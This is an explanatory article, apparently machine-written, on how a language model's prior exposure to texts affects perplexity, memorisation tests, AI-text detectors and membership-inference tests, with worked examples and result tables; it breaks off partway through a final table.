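# How prior exposure in training data distorts model judgements of originality and authorship

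## What does it mean for a model to find a text familiar?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing. People use these models to answer questions, draft essays and write code, and also to evaluate writing. Models now grade other models' answers, judge whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay, guess who wrote an anonymous review, and assess whether an idea is new. A model used this way has already processed a large share of the world's published text, possibly including the passage it is assessing. That prior exposure can affect judgements that should depend on something else, such as the quality of an argument.

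Researchers often call this effect familiarity. The term refers to things people can measure rather than to a feeling, and most of the measurements start from the probabilities a model gives to words.

### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a model that, after "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while "of" and "wasn't" would get very little. To write text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

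The probabilities come from training. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game named after Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage word by word and hears the right answer after every mistake. Similarly, after a wrong guess, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the correct token gets a higher probability in that context next time. Training therefore directly raises the probability of text in the training data. A single appearance of a sentence usually moves the weights only a little, and much of that movement also helps with similar sentences, which is how a model picks up grammar. A sentence that recurs thousands of times pushes the weights the same way each time.

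The probability that a model assigns to a whole text is its likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Likelihood is awkward to use directly. Every extra token multiplies in another number no greater than one, so a long text gets a tiny likelihood even when each of its words is easy to predict. Programs therefore add up logarithms instead of multiplying, and researchers usually report perplexity, which corrects for length:

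perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Here n is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared, and the sum runs over the whole text. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms, flips the sign, and undoes the logarithm. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define perplexity as the nth root of one over the likelihood, which gives the same number.

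If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the natural logarithms add up to about −0.485 and average −0.121, so the perplexity is exp(0.121), or about 1.13. For another four-token text with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, the logarithms add up to −8.11 and average −2.03, so the perplexity is about 7.6. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 7.6 equally likely tokens at each step, while in the first text it had hardly any choice to make.

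Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. If red was very common in another model's training data, that model might give it a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is only 1.89, but on five blues in a row it would be 10, much worse than the first model's 3.

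Perplexity also depends on how it is calculated, so a report that an essay "has a perplexity of 20" means little without those details. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. The amount of preceding text the model sees also changes the result. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example in which the perplexity of an older model, GPT-2 Large, on one fixed set of articles drops from 19.44 to 16.44 only because the model sees more of the preceding text at each step.

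### Three reasons for low perplexity

Low perplexity means a text is predictable to a particular model. This can happen for at least three quite different reasons.

The model may have memorised the text. The standard example is the US Constitution, which appears so often on the web that a model trained on enough copies can predict the wording almost token by token. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the same effect can distort evaluations. If a test sentence was also in the training data, the model assigns it an artificially high probability and looks better at predicting language than it is.

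Alternatively, the text may be formulaic. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the sequence "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned how to count can continue it correctly even if the sequence never appeared in training. Everyday language can also be predictable, to a lesser degree. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) gives the example "I'd like a cup of", where "coffee" is a much easier guess than "spiders". People who write in a formal legal or academic style also tend to produce predictable sentences without copying anyone.

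Finally, a model may have written the text. A model generates text by picking tokens in proportion to their probability, so its output consists largely of tokens that it rated as likely. That output will therefore usually have low perplexity under the same model, and often under a second model with similar training data.

Perplexity alone cannot separate these cases, because it is calculated only from a list of probabilities, which doesn't record why they were high. The values 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9 give a perplexity of 1.13 whether they come from a clause of the Constitution, a line from a numbered list, or the polite last sentence of a chatbot's reply.

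Telling the cases apart takes a second piece of evidence. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) describes two common additions. One is to divide the model's score by the size of the text after compression with zlib, since repetitive text compresses well and ought to be easy to predict. The other is to run a comparable second model on the text to see whether the text is predictable in general or only to the model under study. These help with formulaic text, but if a passage is unusually predictable to only one model, that model might have either memorised it or written it.

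The categories also overlap in practice. A software licence is both formulaic and endlessly copied, and a chatbot can quote scripture.

### Exposure, memorisation and familiarity

Exposure, memorisation and familiarity are distinct. Exposure is how often a text, an author's writing or a piece of information appeared in the training data. Memorisation is a trained model's ability to reproduce or predict a training text almost word for word. Familiarity is an estimate of how much a model has learned about a text or an author, which researchers infer either from low perplexity or from the model's self-reports.

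Exposure, memorisation and low perplexity often occur separately. A model may have been exposed to an obscure blog post once in training without memorising any retrievable part of it. A bland new sentence about ordering coffee can have low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. When a prolific columnist publishes a new essay, the model has had no exposure to that text but may have had a great deal to its author.

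Some developers and research groups publish the text that models train on, so exposure to a phrase can be measured by counting how often it appears. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that does this. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, just as all words beginning with "pre" sit together in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last entries and calculates the count from the distance between them. This works for phrases of any length and takes a fraction of a second even in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

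The engine's weakness is that it counts only exact matches. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dreaming Up Authors* that small differences in capitalisation or punctuation can change the count a lot. A paraphrase or translation will not show up at all. Prashanth and colleagues supplemented exact counts with a search for passages of similar meaning, then checked which of those also had similar wording.

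The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the start of a training text and see whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the example of the training sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", which counts as extractable if the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with those exact digits. Prashanth and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the model is given 32 tokens and must reproduce the next 32 exactly.

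This test has errors in both directions. It can miss memorised text because it normally checks only the continuation produced by taking the most probable token at every step. Real systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, so *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) estimates how many attempts it would take to get the passage at least once with a given probability. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, the single-continuation test may well miss it, but somebody who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

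The test can also count a perfectly reproduced passage as memorised when the model worked it out rather than stored it, as with the counting sequence above. To address this, Prashanth and colleagues call a hit recitation if the corpus holds at least six copies, reconstruction if the text follows a simple repeating or counting template, and recollection if neither applies. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) dispute whether recollection is a distinct kind of memorisation. They prefer to divide hits into guessed text, where the prompt largely determines the continuation, and recalled text, which covers the rest.

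*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) offers a method that is cleaner in principle. It defines memorisation as the change in a model's prediction of a text when that text is left out of training. A counting sequence would score close to zero because it would be about as predictable either way, while an arbitrary phone number would score higher. Estimating this change requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which is too expensive to do with large ones.

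The developers of most leading commercial models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. They can run continuation tests on texts they suspect were included, but they have no corpus in which to confirm a match. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the usual workaround of treating the public internet as a stand-in for the training set. Even perplexity may be unavailable, because many companies do not release token probabilities. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had to leave GPT-4 out of their perplexity analysis in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* for this reason. A researcher can compute perplexity under an open model instead, but the result then measures how well the open model predicts the text, which may differ from how well the closed model does.

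Researchers estimate a model's exposure to a text using a public number that should rise and fall with that exposure. Zhong and colleagues use citation counts for academic papers, reasoning that people mention much-cited papers more often online. They checked this proxy against Google search hits and against counts in open corpora. Search hits were a poor measure by themselves. A query for a paper called "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million results, although nobody had cited the paper. Citation counts are steadier, but they measure attention from academics, and nobody outside the developer knows how closely that attention tracks a paper's presence in a particular training set.

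Another option is to ask the model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) has the model rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. This takes little effort and works on any model that accepts a prompt, but the model's self-report can be wrong.

### Judges, detectors and membership tests

Three kinds of tool are exposed to the ambiguity of low perplexity.

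A judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work. Typically, a developer gives it a question and two answers and asks which answer is better. This procedure doesn't calculate perplexity, but Wataoka and colleagues hypothesize that judges still give predictable text better marks.

A detector classifies a text as written by a human or a machine. Some detectors compute perplexity and treat a low value as a sign of machine writing. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, or are general-purpose models prompted for the task, and it is harder to say how much predictability affects their output.

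Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest test treats a low loss on the text, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, as evidence that it was. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, stress how similar this is to detecting machine-written text, since training texts and machine-written texts both tend to get high likelihoods. One tool can therefore classify a passage as machine-written while another classifies it as training data, based on the same low loss.

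Researchers mostly use two measures to judge how well a detector or a membership test works. One is the false-positive rate, which for a detector is the share of human texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 1,000 honest essays will accuse about ten innocent students. The rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text as machine-written.

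The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a machine-written text, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, here a human-written text. Suppose a detector gives three machine texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags all three machine texts but also one human text. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags no human texts but misses one machine text. The AUC is 0.89 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. This makes it useful for comparing methods but less informative for a student accused of submitting machine-written work.

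An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, human texts tend to get higher "machine" scores than machine texts. A detector that relies on perplexity could score below 0.5 if the human texts it was tested on were famous enough.

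## Why do some detectors take famous human texts for machine writing?

In 2023, social media users shared screenshots of AI detectors labelling the US Constitution as machine-written. Ars Technica reported that GPTZero, a commercial detector, rated a section of it as "likely to be written entirely by AI", and its competitor ZeroGPT also labelled it AI-generated. OpenAI's own classifier returned "unclear". Detectors also flagged passages from the Bible.

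GPTZero flags text that a language model is likely to produce. Its creator, Edward Tian, said it flags the Constitution because training data contains many copies of it, so models learn to produce similar text.

The simplest detector of this type labels a text as machine-written if its perplexity under one open language model is below a threshold. This works fairly well on ordinary prose. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared human and ChatGPT answers to questions on subjects such as finance and medicine. Under GPT-2 Small, an old model, the human answers had a median perplexity of 44.3 and the ChatGPT answers 11.4, so a threshold such as 20 would classify most of them correctly. Their perplexity detectors reached AUCs of about 0.89 to 0.93.

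A memorised text can have a perplexity far below any sensible threshold, whoever wrote it. *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) demonstrates this with the Declaration of Independence, coloured according to its perplexity under GPT-2. The whole text was highly predictable, and the first sentence, which other documents reproduce most often, was even more so. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a rival kind of detector.

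GPTZero also measured "burstiness", or how much a text varies from sentence to sentence, because human writing tends to be more uneven. The Declaration still looks machine-written on this measure because its perplexity is low throughout.

### How Binoculars corrects perplexity

Perplexity thresholds also have a problem unrelated to famous texts. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls it the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will have high perplexity when the detector scores it without the request, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. The detector may then label the answer as human. It may also label a person's "4, 5, 6" as machine writing, because those numbers are predictable after "1, 2, 3" whoever continues the sequence.

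The detector Binoculars tries to estimate how surprising a text ought to be. It uses two open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of Falcon-7B trained further to follow instructions.

The program first calculates the text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is the average surprise at the tokens that actually appeared. The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Then, at each position in the text, the program takes the surprise Falcon-7B-Instruct assigns to every token that could have come next and averages these values, weighting each by the probability Falcon-7B gives that token. The average over all positions is the log cross-perplexity. It estimates what the text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct would have been if Falcon-7B had picked every token.

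The score is the ratio of the two:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Suppose that at some position both models give three candidate words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The surprises are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, and their weighted average is 1.03. If the writer chose the likeliest word, the ratio at this position is 0.69/1.03, or 0.67. If the writer chose the least likely word, it is 1.56. (The real program averages over the whole text before dividing.)

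Human texts score around 1 on average, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine-written. Hans and colleagues chose that threshold because it gave the best accuracy on a collection of human and machine texts. A GPT-4 paragraph about the capybara had a high log-perplexity of 2.20 but a score of only 0.73, so Binoculars classified it correctly. On datasets of news, stories and student essays, the method detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

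### The test on eleven famous texts

Hans and colleagues also ran Binoculars on 11 well-known texts that language models might have memorised. It labelled three of them as machine-written, and the Constitution had the lowest score. The table shows seven of the texts, and the other four scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
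| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | machine |
| Snippet from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" (Bob Dylan) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| Snippet from a Harry Potter book | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" (unreleased Dylan song) | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | human |

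The denominator, cross-perplexity, cancels much of the effect of memorisation. If both models have memorised a passage, both put most of their probability on the same next word, so the cross-perplexity falls along with the perplexity. It was 0.88 for the Constitution and between 2.6 and 3.3 for most of the other texts. With a denominator of 2.8, the Constitution would have scored 0.24 instead of 0.76.

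But the cancellation is incomplete, because a memorised passage uses the model's most likely word nearly every time, while a model picking words at random according to its own probabilities sometimes picks less likely ones. Suppose both models give the correct next word of a memorised passage a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. The surprise at the correct word is 0.105, but the expected surprise is 0.555 because it includes the small chance of each very surprising alternative. The ratio at that position is therefore only 0.19. Real passages also contain some less predictable words, so their scores don't fall that far.

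Memorisation does not fully explain these results. "Blowin' in the Wind" is almost as predictable as the "I have a dream" speech, yet Binoculars classified it as human. Hans and colleagues call that classification confident, although the score of 0.92 is very close to the threshold. Binoculars flagged the *Cosmos* snippet as machine-written even though its perplexity of about 11 (the exponential of 2.39) is higher than one would expect for a memorised text. Eleven hand-picked texts are too few to give an error rate. A better test would pair each famous text with an obscure one in the same style, since the Constitution, for example, is formal legal prose as well as a heavily copied document. The two Dylan songs come closest to such a pair.

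Hans and colleagues argue that labelling the Constitution as machine text is consistent with what Binoculars measures, the likelihood that a similar language model could have generated the text. A model could plausibly generate a text it has memorised, even though a human wrote it. They suggest that flagging such text may be acceptable or even desirable in plagiarism detection, since a student who hands in a famous speech is still submitting someone else's work. It would be undesirable for a developer removing machine-written text from a training corpus, because the filter would also remove some of the best-known human writing.

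This is a reasonable defence of the score, but most people who use a detector want to know who wrote the text. When a detector flags the Constitution, the mistake is obvious because everyone knows that people wrote it, but the same mistake is harder to spot with an unknown student's essay.

### Predictable writing that is not famous

Human writing can also be predictable without being memorised. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

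The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, so a model may have seen some of them in training, but nothing suggests that they were copied across the web as the Constitution was. Liang and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more basic grammar, which makes the next word easier to guess.

To test this, they had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays. Perplexity fell and the average false-positive rate rose to 57%. One weakness of the experiment is that a chatbot did the rewriting, so some of the flagged wording really was machine-written. Their analysis of 1,574 accepted papers from a 2023 machine learning conference avoids this problem because the authors submitted them before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had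 lower average perplexity, even after adjusting for the reviewers' ratings.

Critics questioned how far the result generalises. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that detectors were biased against non-native writers, but accepted that such a bias would be unsurprising in detectors that use perplexity. Liang and colleagues noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that the findings may not apply to current systems.

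Later results vary widely. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review covering medical students, reports a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experimental studies, compared with 3.2% for native speakers. But Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, and correcting the grammar did not change that figure.

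Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker had edited it. One of the three works for the editing company. They applied 13 detectors with default settings. The table shows the false-positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them.

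| Detector | How it works | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | average token probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | compares the text's probability with that of alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The log-likelihood detector, which simply applies a threshold to how predictable a text is, flagged nearly everything. Non-native English can't be the main reason, because the rate stayed the same after a native speaker edited the text. More likely, academic prose is predictable in general, or the default threshold was wrong for it. Editing did affect some of the other detectors. It roughly halved the MAGE classifier's error rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's.

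Binoculars looks excellent in this comparison, but it did very badly on patents. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) tested three detectors on 500 granted European telecom patents. Binoculars flagged 78.3% of the human-written patent claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 61.3%, and an older method, DetectGPT, flagged 80.5%. The problem persisted when Banerjee switched from small models that fit on consumer hardware to the larger ones the detectors' developers had used.

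European patent law requires claims to be clear and concise, and Banerjee argues that this pushes human drafters towards the predictable style of language models. Patents are public once granted, so a model may have memorised some of them, but the legal style is enough to explain a high error rate. The ratio corrects for an odd topic such as the capybara, but not reliably for a genre that leaves writers little choice of words.

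### Trained classifiers

A developer can also skip the perplexity calculation and train a neural network on many examples of human and machine writing. Such a classifier may in practice learn to rely on predictability, which is what perplexity measures, though it could in principle learn unrelated features.

*MAGE* (2023) tested this with texts from ten sources, including news, reviews, stories and scientific abstracts, and with the output of 27 language models. Its best classifier used Longformer, a network designed for long documents. When tested on a kind of text that was not in its training data, the classifier mislabelled 62% of the human texts. To find out why, the researchers calculated each text's perplexity under a Longformer not trained for detection. The mislabelled human texts had much lower perplexity than the correctly labelled ones, and about the same as correctly detected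 machine texts. Machine texts mislabelled as human had unusually high perplexity.

*MAGE* does not establish why those human texts were predictable. It acknowledges that language models may have trained on the public benchmark datasets the texts came from, so memorisation could have contributed, alongside simple style.

The classifier's threshold was also part of the problem. Its AUC on unfamiliar kinds of text was still 0.93, so it usually ranked machine texts above human ones, even though it flagged far too many human texts. After the researchers used a tiny sample of the new material to move the threshold, the share of human texts it labelled correctly rose from 38% to 83%, but it caught 81% of the machine texts instead of 99%.

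Pangram is a trained classifier too, and Emi gives the Declaration of Independence as one reason why the company doesn't use perplexity. Its developers rely on hard-negative mining, in which they search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, add them to the training data with the correct label, and train it again. A perplexity detector can't be corrected in this way, because its score comes from a language model trained to predict text rather than to tell human and machine writing apart. Emi reports that Pangram's false-positive rate fell from 2% to 0.01% as the company repeated this process.

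That method raises a different concern about prior exposure, which is that Pangram might label old books human because it has trained on most of them. Its low error rate on old texts would then be weak evidence about its error rate on new ones. To test this, the blogger veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, bought 45 old books and magazines that did not seem to exist in digital form, cut off the spines and scanned them. Pangram split the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained tables that the AI text-recognition software had invented, in at least one case on a blank page, and Pangram flagged none of the human prose.

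This is good evidence that Pangram's results on old prose don't depend on memorising it. But 8,029 segments are too few to confirm the claimed rate of one error in 10,000. A detector with that rate would average 0.8 errors on them, and zero errors would also be unsurprising at a rate of one in 5,000.

### Error rates in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages. The passages were about 500 words long and came from work that 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists published before 2022.

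| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 |

The AI passages in this table are answers to simple prompts. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction.

Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while Originality.ai is a trained classifier. GPTZero's result therefore shows that using perplexity doesn't by itself give a detector a high error rate. According to Ars Technica, GPTZero also had a neural network trained on human and AI text at its core by 2023, which may explain how it can use perplexity without flagging every predictable passage.

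A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, or six false accusations per 1,000 honest essays. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. Professional writers may also be easier to recognise as human than students or patent lawyers.

Good results for commercial products don't carry over to every trained classifier. Baidya and colleagues trained five classifiers on human and ChatGPT answers, and all five had an AUC of at least 0.994 on other answers from the same dataset. On a second dataset, with different questions and another model's answers, one of them did little better than guessing. A general-purpose chatbot prompted to act as a detector did not beat the best perplexity detectors.

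Detectors can do even worse in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free classifiers on Kazakh. One of them flagged 81.4% of the human passages as machine-written and had an AUC of 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Detectors that use a language model's probabilities falsely flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of human passages once the researchers had set their thresholds on Kazakh human writing, but they missed much of the machine text.

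None of these large tests includes a set of famous texts, and there seems to be no systematic recent study of how current detectors handle them. The available evidence is anecdotal. veryfineprint mentions that ZeroGPT flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence. In a 2026 forum thread, jemmyw complained that Pangram was bad at recognising articles from before AI, while johnfn reported that it had labelled the US Constitution as 100% human-written. Even a careful check of the Constitution would now be hard to interpret, because detectors' mistakes on it have been notorious since 2023 and a developer could easily have added it to the training data with the right label. Texts that are heavily copied online but have never featured in arguments about detectors, such as standard software licences or popular song lyrics, would make a better test.

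## Why do tests for training data confuse memorised text with machine-written text?

Membership tests, which check whether a text was in a model's training data, often misclassify new machine-written text as training data. A publisher who relied on one could accuse a company of training on a text that did not exist when the model was trained. Detectors of machine-written text make the opposite mistake when they flag a memorised text such as the US Constitution. Both mistakes occur because detectors and membership tests use nearly the same calculations.

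### The main tests and their twins

The loss test flags any text with a low loss, including text that would be easy to predict even if the model had not been trained on it. Most other membership tests therefore try to correct for this baseline predictability.

The reference test takes a text's loss under the model in question and subtracts its loss under a second, comparable model. If an article has a loss of 2.0 under the first model and 2.3 under the second, the difference of −0.3 suggests that the first model may have trained on it. A counting sequence with a loss of 0.1 under both models has a difference of zero. The zlib test instead divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

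Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, commonly the lowest 20%. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens the model could not have guessed, such as a surname or a figure, and that training on the text makes those tokens more likely. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.01. Min-K% keeps only the last, so the score is its logarithm, −4.6. If training raised that probability to 0.3, the score would rise to −1.2. The average log probability of all five tokens would rise by only 0.7, so the change is easier to see in the Min-K% score.

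Min-K%++ adds a correction at each position. It takes the logarithm of the actual token's probability, subtracts the average log-probability expected under the model's predictions, and divides by the standard deviation. If a model gives three candidate words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely word scores 0.92 and the least likely −1.59. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore doesn't count as surprising if the model had about twenty similarly likely options.

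The neighbourhood attack uses a second model to replace some of the words in a text, then checks whether the tested model has a lower loss on the original than on the altered versions on average. A large gap suggests that the tested model learned the exact wording.

DetectGPT, the machine-text detector, makes the same comparison for a different reason. A model tends to write text that almost any small change would make less probable under that model. Koike and colleagues express both methods with a single formula, and the two got identical scores in their tests. Other tests for training data also closely resemble detectors. The loss test is the same method as a perplexity detector. The detector Fast-DetectGPT, like the training-data test Min-K%++, compares actual with expected log-probability and divides the difference by a standard deviation. Binoculars, another detector, resembles the reference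 test in using a second model.

### One optimal statistic for both tasks

Koike and colleagues also proved that, under strong assumptions, the best possible detector and the best possible membership test calculate the same number:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Here P_M(x) is the probability that the model M produces the text x, and P_Q(x) is the probability of x in human writing. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma: at any given false-positive rate, the most powerful test between two exact hypotheses uses the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other.

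In detection, the two hypotheses are:

- H₀: x comes from human writing, with probability P_Q(x).
- H₁: x comes from the model, with probability P_M(x).

The evidence is the text itself, so the lemma gives P_M(x)/P_Q(x) immediately.

In membership inference, the evidence is the trained model, and the hypotheses concern how its developer put together the training set:

- H₀: the training set is N random draws from human writing.
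- H₁: the training set is N − 1 random draws plus one copy of x that somebody put there.

Koike and colleagues assume that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training set perfectly. The probability it gives to a text x is then x's share of the training set, so if x occurs k times among N training texts, P_M(x) = k/N. The rest of the model contains no further evidence, because once k is known, the remaining training texts are random draws under both hypotheses.

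That leaves the question of how likely k copies are in each case. Write q for P_Q(x). Under H₀, k follows a binomial distribution with N draws. Under H₁, one copy is certain and the other k − 1 have to come from N − 1 draws. The ratio is

[C(N−1, k−1) · q^(k−1) · (1−q)^(N−k)] / [C(N, k) · q^k · (1−q)^(N−k)] = k/(Nq)

The powers of 1 − q cancel, one q remains in the denominator, and the two binomial coefficients reduce to k/N. Since k/N is P_M(x) and q is P_Q(x), the result is P_M(x)/P_Q(x), the same ratio as before.

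For example, suppose a training set has a million texts and x makes up two in a million of everything people write. About two copies should turn up by chance. If the model's probabilities indicate six copies, the ratio is 6/2 = 3, so six copies are three times as likely if somebody added x as if nobody did. If they indicate only one copy, the ratio is 1/2 = 0.5, which is evidence that nobody added it.

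### Where the assumptions matter

That last case shows that the theorem uses an unusual definition of membership, since the ratio is below 1 even though the training set contains one copy of x. The proof concerns whether someone inserted an extra copy, while a copyright holder wants to know whether there was any copy at all. For a perfectly fitted model, the copyright holder's question would be trivial, because any probability above zero would prove that the text was in the training set.

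A model that fits its training data perfectly gives each text a probability equal to its share of that data, which leaves none for any other text. It can only resample its training data, so every text it produces is a training text. This also makes it less surprising that tests for training data and tests for machine-written text use the same statistic.

Real models generate new sentences, assign some probability to every text, and are trained on most of their data about once. A new machine-written paragraph can therefore have a high likelihood even if the model was never trained on it, while training once on a human-written paragraph may barely change its likelihood. Koike and colleagues accept that for models trained in a single pass, other measures may reveal membership better than likelihood does. Their theorem also does not settle whether another measure could separate machine text from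 training text, because both of its tests use ordinary human writing as the alternative and neither compares machine text with training text directly.

The ratio can fail to show that a widely copied text was in the training data. If the Constitution made up one in a million human texts, a billion texts chosen at random for training would include about 1,000 copies. If the model also gave it a probability of one in a million, the ratio would be 1. An ideal detector would then have no reason to call the Constitution machine-written, however low its perplexity. But an ideal membership test based on this ratio would also find no evidence that the model had trained on it, despite the 1,000 copies.

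Nobody can calculate P_Q, so tools use substitutes, which differ in how well they correct for a text's fame. The zlib test cannot correct for it, because compressed size doesn't depend on how often people have copied a text. A second language model that has memorised the same text can correct for it at least partly, which is why Binoculars came closer to a correct answer on the Constitution than raw perplexity would have. In a membership test, the same correction removes evidence that the model trained on the text. If both models memorised a famous speech, the reference test gives a difference near zero, although both trained on it.

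### Do the same methods win at both tasks?

Koike and colleagues ran 15 methods on two tasks: identifying training data and detecting machine-written text. They tested identification of training data on five Pythia models with the MIMIR benchmark, which takes its training texts from the training portion of the Pile, a large public collection, and its unseen texts from the test portion. They tested detection of machine-written text on RAID, a benchmark of human and machine writing in eight genres, with output from three open models.

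They then ranked the methods by average AUC on each task. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 across all methods and 0.78 among the ten strongest on membership. Binoculars had the best average on both tasks, although its developers built it only for detection. Min-K%, a membership method, did about as well as strong detectors on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where the researchers had to calculate the scores with smaller open models.

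These correlations support the view that the methods measure much the same thing. Binoculars ranked first on both tasks, but its AUCs were at least 0.995 for detecting machine-written abstracts, books, news and poetry, and only 0.50 to 0.61 for detecting training data from Wikipedia, general web pages and medical papers. The membership ranking therefore orders weak methods by small differences. Several of the methods are also near-copies of each other, so some agreement between the rankings was inevitable. Koike and colleagues stress that their proof does not directly imply that the rankings should match.

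### Machine text can look more like training data than training data does

The most direct evidence of this confusion comes from Naseh and Mireshghallah's *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*. They ran five membership tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021. First they compared Wikipedia passages from its training data with human-written passages it had not seen. Then they replaced the unseen passages with machine-written ones, which another model generated by continuing the first 30 tokens of each unseen passage for up to 200 tokens.

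An AUC above 0.5 means that the real training passages usually looked more like training data than the others did.

| Source of the unseen text | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
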